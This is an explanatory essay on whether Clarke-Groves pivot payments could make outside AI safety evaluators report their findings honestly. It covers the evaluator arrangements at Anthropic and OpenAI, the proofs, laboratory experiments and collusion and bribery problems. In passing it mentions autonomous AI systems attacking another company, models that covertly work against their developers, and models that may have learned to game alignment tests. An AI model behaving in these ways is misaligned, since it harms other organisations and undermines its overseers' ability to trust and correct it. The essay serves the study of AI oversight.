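# Clarke-Groves pivot payments for independent AI safety evaluators: truthful reporting and collusion

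## Who evaluates frontier models, who pays them, and why honest reporting is in doubt

A Clarke-Groves pivot payment is a charge on a participant in a joint decision, equal to the loss that their report causes the other participants. It is zero if the report doesn't change the decision. Economists devised it in the early 1970s for public projects such as bridges and parks, where people know privately what a project is worth to them and often have a reason to exaggerate. Under fairly strong assumptions, the charge makes honesty each participant's best choice, whatever the others report.

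The idea might carry over to the safety of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Outside organisations, called evaluators, test a model or the safety practices of its developer, the company that builds it, and report on them. An evaluator's finding is what it has learned, for instance that the model can plan a cyberattack or that a safeguard fails. An evaluator that depends on the developer may have reasons to report something different from its finding.

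### Outside evaluation in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its public release. That began to change in September 2026, after autonomous systems built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

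Anthropic's main partner is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic announced the partnership on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside banks. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance and decides what falls within those categories. EconoTimes says Anthropic provides equipment and workspace but mentions no fee. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR has other funding, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August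 2026.

The consulting firm Accenture works on different terms. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture's staff will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so each company is the other's customer. Anthropic has said that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source of funding exists yet. It aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators. No common standard sets what evaluators may see or must report, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publication rights than it gives METR.

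OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. It also receives the report in advance and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish results about such models.

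Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire, whose researchers study the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI staff, an arrangement that Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. Public accounts of these three agreements cover access more than fees.

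Critics doubt that the assessors have the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

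In all of these arrangements, the developer decides whether to release the model. Anthropic says it invites evaluators in because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions. Transluce's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce's terms don't include a vote on what OpenAI does next. Pivot payments would require a body that commits in advance to a rule for determining the release decision from the evaluators' reports.

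### Misleading without lying

An evaluator that wants to please a developer can often do so by leaving things out, without writing anything false. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, assesses how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, the rest of the report would still have been true, but readers would have assumed they were seeing all the important evidence. Apollo Research has secured a similar right to explain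 publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot, but such a right helps only if the evaluator chooses to use it.

Evaluators can also soften a finding through wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the second document it published that day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, and added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A more timid evaluator could have emphasized the agreement and mentioned the threshold only in passing. Developers often comment on drafts, which gives them a chance to ask for this kind of change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section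 in Anthropic's Risk Report* that under earlier terms Anthropic could even veto a review. They made small wording changes after Anthropic's feedback and say that none of these changed a conclusion. That is somewhat reassuring, but readers who see only the final text can't verify it.

Distortion is hardest to spot when it comes from leaving out a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly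 said that an evaluator who tests a model without the software that lets it act as an agent may miss what the two can do together. An evaluator can therefore test the final model alone, truthfully report finding nothing, and still leave the public with a false impression. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the evaluator chose an easier test, the developer did not allow a harder one, or the money ran out, and each of these sometimes happens.

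A second expert could ordinarily expose a slanted report by repeating the work, but this is harder when experts don't agree on how to do the work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Two competent and honest evaluators could therefore disagree, so a conflicting second report would not show that the first was dishonest. An evaluator's finding is thus private information that outsiders often have no good way to check, even afterwards.

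### What an evaluator stands to lose

Evaluators need access to a model, and its developer controls that access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not yet settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while the terms of its second are still open. Transluce has promised to disclose which requests OpenAI granted or declined. This discourages OpenAI from punishing an unfavorable report by restricting access, but OpenAI still decides how much access to give.

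Fees work in the same direction. Accenture is the clearest case, since Anthropic pays it to find faults in Anthropic's models and it presumably wants the contract to run its full five years. The prospect of a job with the developer is a subtler problem because it tempts individual evaluators rather than their organisation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1, which includes a question about whether anyone on an evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left the developer, used to consult for it, or have a job offer from it. One member of the team behind METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the team could still correctly answer "No" to the question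 about simultaneous employment. Scientific journals are stricter. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

Some pressures would push evaluators to overstate risks. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire is partly owned by a competitor that benefits when OpenAI does badly. The public announcements do not establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

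Bak-Coleman concludes that the standard makes captured evaluations look independent. The examples show only that evaluators have reasons to shade their reports and that the current rules overlook several of those reasons, not that anyone acted on them. METR published its disagreement about the early warning threshold while its staff were working in Anthropic's offices, which counts against the bleakest reading. Still, arrangements that rely on the character of particular people are fragile, and economists would instead look for payment rules that give evaluators a reason to report truthfully.

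### Mechanism design

Conflict-of-interest rules try to keep people with the wrong incentives away from the work. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that produced the pivot payment, keeps the same people and changes their financial incentives. It assumes that each participant knows something the decision should depend on. A designer announces in advance a rule that sets, for every possible set of reports, the decision and how much each participant pays or receives. Knowing the rule, the participants then choose what to report.

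Suppose that if a developer releases a model now instead of later, evaluator A would lose $50,000, B would gain $20,000 and C would gain $10,000. Economists call each figure the participant's value, but "stake" is a better word here because it measures what the evaluator gets out of the release, not how dangerous the model is. The stakes add up to −$20,000, so a body that wanted the best total for the three evaluators would delay the release.

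The body does not know the stakes, however, so it has to ask. If it simply adds up the answers and releases the model when the total is positive, B can claim 60 instead of 20. The total rises to +20, the body releases the model, and B is 20 better off. C can exaggerate too, and A, expecting this, may answer −500. The total soon becomes useless to the body. A pivot payment would charge B for the loss that its inflated claim imposes on A and C together, which here is more than B gains.

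The aim is to make honesty a dominant strategy, a choice at least as good for a participant as any other, whatever the others do. Many mechanisms achieve only something weaker, in which honesty is the best choice on average if the others are honest too. A participant must then judge what the others know and how they will behave. A dominant strategy removes that need, which suits evaluators who work under separate confidentiality agreements and cannot see one another's evidence. The guarantee covers an evaluator acting alone and does not extend to two who agree on their reports beforehand.

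The revelation principle justifies considering only rules that ask people directly for what they know. Allan Gibbard (1973) proved it for dominant strategies and Roger Myerson (1979) for the weaker standard. If any mechanism, however elaborate, can bring about a certain pattern of decisions, then so can one that asks for the information directly and makes a true answer the best one. For some desired patterns, though, no mechanism may exist. A truthful mechanism may also have untruthful equilibria, in which some reports are false but no participant can gain by changing only their own.

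### From auctions to AI safety

William Vickrey contributed the first part of the mechanism in "Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders" (1961). In Vickrey's auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $100 to a bidder, bidding $120 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $100 and $120, in which case the bidder wins but overpays. Bidding $80 changes it only when the best rival bid is between $80 and $100, in which case the bidder loses a painting they could have bought for less than $100. Bidding $100 is never worse than either. If the other bids are honest, the winner pays what the painting was worth to the runner-up, who would otherwise have won it.

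Edward Clarke extended that idea to decisions that bind everyone. In "Multipart Pricing of Public Goods" (1971), he proposed that anyone whose report changes the collective decision should pay for the loss this causes everyone else. Such a person is pivotal, which gives the payment its name. Theodore Groves, in "Incentives in Teams" (1973), described a family of payments that make honesty a dominant strategy, and Clarke's charge belongs to it. Economists usually call mechanisms with such payments Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

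*Mechanism Design for AI Safety*, an undated research note, suggests using pivot payments for AI safety reporting. The participants are a planning module, a perception module and a safety monitor within a single AI system, each with private information about its own level of risk. The rule picks the configuration with the lowest total risk, and each module pays for the extra risk its presence creates for the others. The note lists the main weaknesses: the payments do not balance, participants may prefer to stay out, several of them can coordinate their reports, and finding the best configuration may take too much computation. For companies and outside testers, the note uses other instruments, including liability, insurance and rewards for reported flaws.

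The proposal therefore differs from how METR or Accenture works. Neither the terms that Transluce published nor the reported terms of the work at Anthropic include anything like a pivot payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. An engineer who builds a planning module can also write its objective so that a charge counts against it, even if no money changes hands. An organisation already has its own objectives and salaries to pay, so the charge would have to be in real money and large enough to outweigh whatever the evaluator hopes to get from the developer.

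## How the pivot payment is calculated and why honesty is the best reply

An evaluator's report determines whether that evaluator makes a pivot payment, but the size of the payment depends only on what the other evaluators report. This separation makes honesty the best reply, and the stakes of A, B and C are simple enough to verify that by hand.

### Calculating the payment

Each evaluator reports how much it values releasing the model now instead of later, in thousands of dollars, with delay counted as zero. The body adds up the reports, releases the model if the total is above zero and otherwise delays it. If there were more options, such as a release to a few vetted customers, each evaluator would report a figure for every option and the body would choose the option with the highest total.

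The body works out what an evaluator owes by repeating the decision without that evaluator's report. If the decision stays the same, the evaluator pays nothing. If it changes, the evaluator is pivotal and pays the amount the others lose from having that report counted, according to their own reports.

In symbols, let d stand for an option and let Oᵢ(d) be the total stake in that option reported by everyone except evaluator i. Let d* be the option the body chooses when it counts all the reports, and d° the option it would choose if it left out i's report. Evaluator i then pays

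pᵢ = Oᵢ(d°) − Oᵢ(d*)

The payment is never negative, because d° is the best option according to the others' reports. The payment is zero when d° and d* are the same.

If all three evaluators are honest, they report −50, +20 and +10. The total is −20, so the body delays the release. The payments are as follows.

| Evaluator | Report | Total of the other two | Decision without it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
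| A | −50 | +30 | Release | 30 |
| B | +20 | −40 | Delay | 0 |
| C | +10 | −30 | Delay | 0 |

Only A is pivotal. B and C would together have gained 30 from a release, which A's report prevents. The money goes to the body, not to B and C, because compensating them for the losses they report would give them a reason to exaggerate.

### Trying to beat the charge

A does worse if it understates its concern to avoid the charge. If it reports −20, the total rises to +10, the body releases the model and A pays nothing. But A then suffers the full loss of 50 from the release, which is more than the 30 it would have paid by reporting honestly. Exaggerating doesn't help either. A report of −500 produces the same delay and the same charge of 30, because the 30 is calculated from B's and C's reports.

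B is tempted to overstate the release's value. If it claims +60 and so brings about the release, it has to pay 40, because the total without B would have been −40. The release is worth only 20 to B, so it loses 20 by lying. Without the charge, it would have gained 20.

In effect, the rule lets each evaluator buy a change in the decision at a price fixed by the others' reports. The reports of B and C together favour release, and A can buy a delay for 30. A delay is worth 50 to A, so A should buy it. The reports of A and C together favour delay, and B can buy a release for 40, but a release is worth only 20 to B, so B should not buy it. An evaluator who reports honestly buys the change exactly when they value it at more than the price, much as an honest bidder does in Vickrey's auction.

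Honesty is A's best reply whatever the others report. Suppose B does claim +60. The reports of B and C now total +70, and if A honestly reports −50, the body releases the model and A loses 50. A could stop the release by reporting −100, but it would pay 70 to avoid a loss of 50. B's lie has therefore produced the wrong decision, and the rule doesn't protect A from the resulting loss.

### The general argument

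The proof for any number of evaluators and options takes only a few lines. It assumes that an evaluator's welfare is its stake in the decision plus whatever money it receives or minus whatever it pays, an assumption that economists call quasi-linear utility. Write vᵢ(d) for evaluator i's true stake in option d. After the decision and the payment, i is left with

vᵢ(d*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(d*) + Oᵢ(d*)] − Oᵢ(d°)

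The last term depends only on the other evaluators' reports, so evaluator i can't change it. Evaluator i can influence only the part in square brackets, which adds i's true stake in the chosen option to the stakes the others report for it. So i wants the body to choose the option with the highest sum.

The body chooses the option with the highest total of reported stakes, including i's. If i reports its true stake, this total equals the sum in the brackets, so the body chooses the option that i would choose. A false report either leaves the decision unchanged or moves it to an option where the sum in the brackets is no higher. The argument takes the others' reports as given, so it holds whether or not they are truthful.

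*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) presents essentially this reasoning and traces its history. Clarke proved the result for participants whose preferences can be described by a single number, such as A, B and C. Groves and Martin Loeb then proved the general version in 1975.

The terms in square brackets also give evaluators with conflicting interests the same preference. Suppose the body dropped the last term and paid each evaluator the others' reported total for the chosen option, or charged them if that total was negative. With a delay, everyone would get zero. With a release, A would lose 50 and receive 30, B would gain 20 and pay 40, and C would gain 10 and pay 30, so each would end up at −20, the group's total. All three would therefore want the delay, even though B and C would prefer a release without the payments.

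That simpler payment is close to the one that Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, devised for the head of a conglomerate whose divisional managers know more about their divisions than the head does. Groves compared it with two familiar ways of paying managers. One is a wage paid only for making the right decision, which requires the head to know already what the right decision was. The other is a share of the whole company's profit, which requires the head to observe that profit. Under Groves's rule, each manager keeps their own division's profit and also receives the head's estimate of the other divisions' combined profits, less a constant. The head calculates this estimate from the managers' reports and needs no independent way to check them.

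Groves's original theorem was a little weaker than the later ones. It showed that sending accurate information is a manager's best choice when the other managers do the same. But it already had the feature that matters for AI evaluation, which is that a body can calculate the payment even if it can't verify an evaluator's report.

### The evaluator that stops the release pays

The results for A, B and C may look perverse. Only A pays, even though A's report prevents a release that would have left the three evaluators 20 worse off overall. B and C wanted the release and pay nothing.

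The charge applies to any report that changes the decision, not only to warnings. If B's stake really were +60, the body would release the model and B would pay 40. But if most evaluators stand to gain from a release, as they may when they depend on the developer for access or fees, the charge will tend to fall on whoever opposes it.

It also falls on lone dissenters. Add a fourth evaluator, D, with a stake of −50 like A's. The total becomes −70, and if the body leaves out either A or D, the remaining reports still add up to −20. Neither is pivotal, so neither pays. An objection that someone else duplicates costs nothing, while an objection that only one evaluator raises can be expensive. This is unfortunate, since one reason to hire several independent evaluators is that one of them may notice what the rest have missed. (It also gives evaluators who coordinate a way to escape the charge.)

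Once the evaluation is under way, A has no reason to withdraw. Without its report, the body would release the model and A would lose 50, so A does better by paying 30. But an organisation deciding whether to become an evaluator would have a reason to decline, because under this scheme it could be charged but never paid.

The usual fix is for the body to pay each evaluator a fixed fee for taking part, whatever it reports. If the fee is 100, A ends up 70 ahead, and B and C each end up 100 ahead. The fee doesn't change anyone's incentive to be honest, because it adds the same 100 to the result of every report. A still loses 20 if it understates its stake, ending up with 50 instead of 70, and B still loses 20 if it claims +60, ending up with 80 instead of 100.

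Groves's original payment already included a constant, a fixed charge that he compared to the price of a franchise. A fee is the same constant with the opposite sign. In *Incentive-based Decentralization*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987) make the same adjustment in a related scheme for two firms on a river, one of which pollutes the other's water. They note that adding a constant to the payments could make both firms willing to participate, and that the best behaviour remains an equilibrium.

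A fee of 50 or more guarantees that A does not lose by taking part, whatever the others report, as long as A reports honestly. An honest evaluator never pays more to change a decision than the change is worth to it, so A can lose at most 50, either because the model is released or because A paid almost that much to stop the release. The body doesn't know A's stake, however, so it would have to set the fee by the largest loss it considers plausible. In the example, it pays out 300 in fees and collects 30, leaving a net cost of 270 that somebody has to cover.

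The fee also has to stay fixed regardless of the decision. Suppose the developer pays it, and A expects next year's fee to shrink by 25 if it blocks the release. A's stake in release, relative to delay, then moves from −50 to −25. If A reports this honestly, the total is +5 and the body releases the model. The reports are honest and the payments work as designed, but the developer has changed the decision from delay to release through its control over A's future fee. A pooled fund that set fees several years in advance would be safer on this point than a developer that renews them annually.

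### Why no other payment will do

Under fairly general conditions, a body that dislikes charging A can't switch to a gentler payment and still keep honesty a dominant strategy. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that any rule that always chooses the option with the highest total and makes honesty dominant must use a Groves payment. Under a Groves payment, each participant receives the others' total reported value of the chosen decision plus a term that the participant's own report can't change. In the pivot payment, that term is −Oᵢ(d°), and adding a fixed fee still leaves it a Groves payment.

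For example, suppose the choice is between release and delay, and B and C report stakes that total +30. Under the pivot rule, A can get a delay by paying 30. If the body lowered that price to 12, an evaluator in A's position with a true stake of −20 would claim −40 and pay 12 to avoid a loss of 20. The body would then delay the release even though the true total was +10.

Now suppose the body raises the price to 45. An evaluator with a true stake of −40 would understate it and accept the release, because losing 40 is better than paying 45. The body would then release the model even though the true total is −10. At any price other than 30, which is what the others stand to lose, an evaluator whose stake falls between that price and 30 does better by lying.

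The argument works only if stakes inside the gap are possible. If the body knew that A's stake was either −50 or −10, a price of 12 would work as well as 30. An evaluator at −50 would pay it, an evaluator at −10 would not, and neither would gain from lying. Holmström points out that such counterexamples are easy to construct when participants can have only a few separate values.

Green and Laffont had avoided the difficulty by allowing participants to have any preferences, or at least any continuous ones. But a designer who could rule out some preferences might still have found a better payment. Holmström largely eliminated this possibility. His theorem requires only that the possible preferences be "smoothly connected", meaning that one can gradually turn any possible set of stakes into any other without passing through stakes the designer has ruled out. Every convex set of preferences qualifies,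 meaning every set in which the average of two possible preferences is also possible. For evaluators who each report a single number, any unbroken range qualifies, such as −100 to +100.

The smoothness condition matters. In an example Holmström gives with two participants, it fails at just one point for each decision, and a payment outside the Groves family also makes honesty dominant. But evaluators' stakes seem unlikely to come in a few known sizes, since they depend on contracts, reputations and future access.

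Holmström considered the theorem bad news, because Groves payments have awkward properties, notably that they need not add up to zero, and narrowing the range of possible preferences usually doesn't help. Under the theorem, a body dealing with AI evaluators can adjust the fees but not the amount an evaluator pays for changing the decision. To change that amount, it must either stop choosing the option with the highest total or accept something weaker than honesty as a dominant strategy.

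### Honest reporting in the laboratory

The proofs show that nobody can gain by lying on their own. To test whether people notice this, economists have assigned each subject a value for an imaginary public project, then had the subjects report their values without consulting one another. Because the experimenters assigned the values, they know what an honest report would be.

The first results were poor. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) explained the payment rule to groups of 5 or 10 people who knew their own values but not each other's. Fewer than 10% of the reports were honest, according to the review of earlier experiments in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Wakayama and colleagues, 2017). Attiyeh and colleagues wrote that "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants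 further practical consideration", but they did not settle why it had failed.

Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, found one likely reason for misreporting. When they explained only the rule, 16% of reports were honest. When they also gave subjects tables showing how much money each report would earn, the figure rose to 47%. The incentives hadn't changed, so much of the misreporting must have come from subjects not understanding them.

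Even with a table, the right answer is hard to spot because, as Kawagoe and Mori observe, in any particular situation some false report does as well as the truth. In the running example, if A and C are honest, B ends up with zero whether it reports +20, −300 or +40. Reporting +35 instead of +20 would hurt B only if the others' total lay between −35 and −20. B could therefore misreport for years without losing anything, and would learn very little from experience.

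Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested whether this flatness matters by comparing the pivot payment with another Groves payment under which misreporting usually lowers a subject's payoff. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), describe the design in detail. For each rule, the researchers ran one session in Tokyo in 1998 and one at Purdue University in 2003, with 20 subjects per session. Subjects had a different partner in each of 8 or 10 rounds, which produced 180 pairs of choices for each rule. They picked a number from a payoff table without seeing the rule or the word "value", which removed most of the complexity that earlier subjects had struggled with.

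In the pivot sessions, one subject's value for the project was −6 and the other's was +8, so the project should have gone ahead. In 90 of the 180 pairs, both subjects made a choice equivalent to honesty. If partners chose independently, roughly 70% of individuals made such a choice, a higher share than in the earlier experiments.

In the other sessions, each pair chose the level of a public good instead of deciding yes or no. One subject's favourite level was 12 and the other's was 17. Each reported a favourite, and the outcome was the average of the two reports. Under the Groves payment for this problem, a subject who misreports by x loses x²/2 (before the researchers rescaled and rounded the payoffs), whatever the partner does, so larger lies lose more. Both subjects reported honestly in 146 of the 180 pairs (81%), and no other combination of reports occurred more than three times.

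Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) offer a theoretical explanation for such failures. Many rules that make honesty dominant also have untruthful equilibria, and some of these lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the subject with a value of −6 reports −20. The partner would have to pay 20 to get a project worth 8, so the partner may as well report 0. Given that report, the first subject has no reason to change either. The two reports are therefore an equilibrium in which the project fails, although its true total value is +2.

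Equilibria are very common under the pivot rule. In the experiment's payoff table, 327 of the 625 possible combinations were equilibria, and the project failed in 165 of those. Two honest subjects earned 420 points between them because one had to pay the pivot charge, but in some of the equilibria where the project failed, nobody paid the charge and the pair earned 476.

Yet the subjects rarely ended up in a bad equilibrium. Of the 90 pairs that were not fully honest, 60 reached an equilibrium in which the project still went ahead, and only one reached a bad equilibrium. The other 29 were not in equilibrium, and the project failed in all of them. This suggests that misreporting was due more to plain error and the small losses from it than to the bad equilibria. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because the same flat payoffs that keep those losses small also create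 the extra equilibria.

Pairs also reached the right decision more often than they reported honestly. Only half the pairs were fully honest, but the project went ahead in 150 of the 180, because many false reports were too close to the truth to change the decision. Homma and colleagues found the same pattern in a longer experiment. They paired students for 20 rounds, gave them only payoff tables and forbade all communication. Both students chose a dominant strategy in 242 of 400 pairs, or 61%, while 370 pairs reached an equilibrium in which the project rightly went ahead. Hiding the partner's payoffs did not significantly change how often pairs chose dominant strategies.

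AI evaluators would have more money at stake than these students and time to take advice. They would also have to work out their own stakes, which the experimenters gave to their subjects. Still, the experiments suggest that a body using pivot payments should give each evaluator a worked table of results as well as a formula.

Asking how long to delay a release might also work better than asking whether to delay it. Saijo and Yamato report that with a finite list of options and no limits on preferences, every efficient rule that makes honesty dominant has extra equilibria. These can disappear when the options lie on a continuous scale and each participant has a single favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Preferences about the length of a delay could fit that description, unless an evaluator wanted the model either released at once or withheld for good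 and thought a three-month delay worse than either.

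## What the scheme assumes about money and stakes

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes quasi-linear utility, which means an evaluator's payoff is the value of its stake plus any money it receives or minus any it pays. This makes sense only if the evaluator can put a money figure on its stake, that figure doesn't depend on the evaluator's wealth, and the evaluator can pay what it owes.

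These conditions were easy to accept in the conglomerate that Groves described. A division's profit is already money, and Groves suggested treating the compensation that the head gives managers as a "success indicator" rather than as pay. That works when the head controls the managers' careers, but a body dealing with independent organisations has to use real money.

### Putting a price on a stake

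A fee or a contract is easy to value in money. Future access to models and a reputation for rigour are harder to price. Some people also work in evaluation because they fear a catastrophe, and might say that no sum could make up for one. Such an evaluator would report whatever figure it took to stop the release, and would then owe the pivot payment for changing the outcome.

Groves noticed that an incentive may also be too small to matter. Economic theory usually assumes that a producer will act to gain even an extra penny, and he left the strength of the incentive out of his analysis. The proof that an evaluator never gains by lying has the same limitation, because an organisation with millions of dollars in the bank may not care about a few thousand.

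Risk aversion does not weaken the incentive to report honestly. Whatever the others report, an evaluator who reports honestly ends up with a total at least as high as any other report would give. Anyone who prefers more money to less will therefore report honestly, however much they fear a large loss, and they don't need to estimate what the others are likely to report.

Wealth effects are more damaging. They arise when the money value of a stake depends on how much money the evaluator has. Suppose A would pay at most 12 to stop a release, because it can spare no more, but would want 50 in compensation to accept one. Under the pivot payment, the reports of B and C set the price of a delay at 30. A would not pay that, so the body would release the model. Under the simpler Groves payment, which gives each evaluator the others' reported total for the chosen option, A would receive only 30 for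 a release. It would report −50, and the body would delay. The decision therefore depends on which payment the body adopted, whereas with quasi-linear utility both payments lead to the same decision.

A has a best report under each payment when there are only two options, but it may have none when there are three. Suppose the body can also choose a limited release, and A has 40 but must keep 15 of it to pay its staff.

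- In one case, the others' reports make a full release free for A, a limited release cost 10 and a delay cost 30. A wants the limited release, because a delay would leave it with only 10.
- In another case, the limited release is free and a delay costs 20. A now wants the delay, which leaves it with 20.

The delay costs 20 more than the limited release in both cases. A has to report in advance how much more it values the delay, and no single figure will get it the option it wants in both cases.

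A fixed fee is no longer neutral either. If a fee of 100 made A willing to pay up to 50 for a delay instead of 12, the fee alone would change the decision from release to delay. A body that set the fees could then influence the decision without changing the payment rule.

### When an evaluator cannot pay

Limited cash causes a cruder problem. If B and C stay at +20 and +10 but A's true stake is −20, the true total is +10 and the body should release the model. A would then lose the 20 gradually, through contracts it failed to win. A has only 12 in cash, so the body can't collect more than that.

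| A's report | Total | Decision | A's loss from release | Charge due | Charge collected | A's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | +10 | Release | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| −50 | −20 | Delay | 0 | 30 | 12 | −12 |

A gains 8 by exaggerating, and the body makes the wrong decision. A nearly empty account has the same effect as lowering the price of a delay from 30 to 12.

The body could reject any report larger than the evaluator's cash. A would then report −12, the total would be +18, and the body would correctly release the model. But it would also release the model if A's true stake were −50 and the true total −20, because A's objection could never count for more than the 12 it has in cash.

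Deposits avoid this, but they have to be large. If reports can run from −100 to +100, A can overturn a total of at most 100, so it would need to deposit 100 to guarantee that it could pay any charge. The body could instead hold back a fee of 100 until after the decision, so A wouldn't have to find the money in advance.

Real evaluators could afford charges of that size. A charge of $30,000 is less than a twentieth of one per cent of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers bill for the use of their models. That is more than 13 times A's charge. (OpenAI, whose systems carried out the attack, paid for the credits.)

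However, the charge depends on the other evaluators' stakes, and some of those could be very large. If a release were worth $20 million to Accenture, a tenth of what it expects to invest each year in its work with Anthropic, an evaluator whose report alone stopped the release could owe that much. That is over a quarter of what METR raised to study autonomous capabilities, assess risks and investigate incidents, and its donors would presumably not want the money spent on such charges. Limited cash therefore matters most when a small nonprofit works alongside a large commercial evaluator, because the nonprofit either can't pay or can exaggerate cheaply.

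### A conflict of interest becomes part of the stake

The original stakes were −50, +20 and +10. If the developer promises C business worth 40 if the body releases the model, C's true stake rises from +10 to +50. C reports it honestly, the total rises from −20 to +20, and the body releases the model. C pays 30, the combined net loss to A and B, and is still 20 better off.

As with the threat to A's future fee, the developer has changed the decision even though the payment rule worked as designed. The body charges C for the effect of the conflict of interest, but the conflict still determines the outcome.

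The developer could have offered less than 40. The total without its help is −20, so a promise of anything above 20 to any evaluator is enough. If the developer promises A 21 in the event of a release, A's stake becomes −29, the total becomes +1 and the body releases the model. A then loses 29 overall, slightly less than the 30 it would have paid to stop the release. The developer spends just over $20,000 to get a decision that may be worth millions to it.

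Medical guideline panels handle such cases differently. Under the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules that Bak-Coleman cites, a panellist with a relevant tie to a company, including one that makes a competing product, may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. If the body excluded C's report in the same way, A's and B's reports would total −30 and the release would not go ahead. Excluding the report requires someone to know about the deal. A pivot payment can be applied without that knowledge, but it gives the body no way to discount what the deal added to C's report.

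### Paying for the report itself

The promise to C depended on the decision. A developer could instead offer C 40 for reporting +50 or more, whatever the body decides. C's true stake is still +10. If C reports it honestly, the body delays and C gets nothing. If C lies and reports +50, the body releases the model, and C gains 10 from the release, pays 30 and collects 40, for a net gain of 20.

This bribe breaks the proof because it adds a sum that C can change by reporting a different number. The body still chooses the option with the highest reported total, but that total no longer reflects the evaluators' true values.

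Both bribes in the example have to exceed 20, but they waste the developer's money in different circumstances. If A's stake were −100, the body would delay release whatever C reported, within reason. A developer that had promised C money on release would then owe nothing, while one that had paid for C's report would have spent 40 for no benefit.

The body can try to prevent bribes for reports by keeping the reports secret, because a developer can't easily reward what it can't see. But an evaluator could still show the developer its report, and secrecy doesn't stop bribes tied to the decision, since everyone can see whether a model is released. Secrecy also suits AI evaluation badly, because publishing is much of what makes an outside evaluator useful, and developers often see drafts first.

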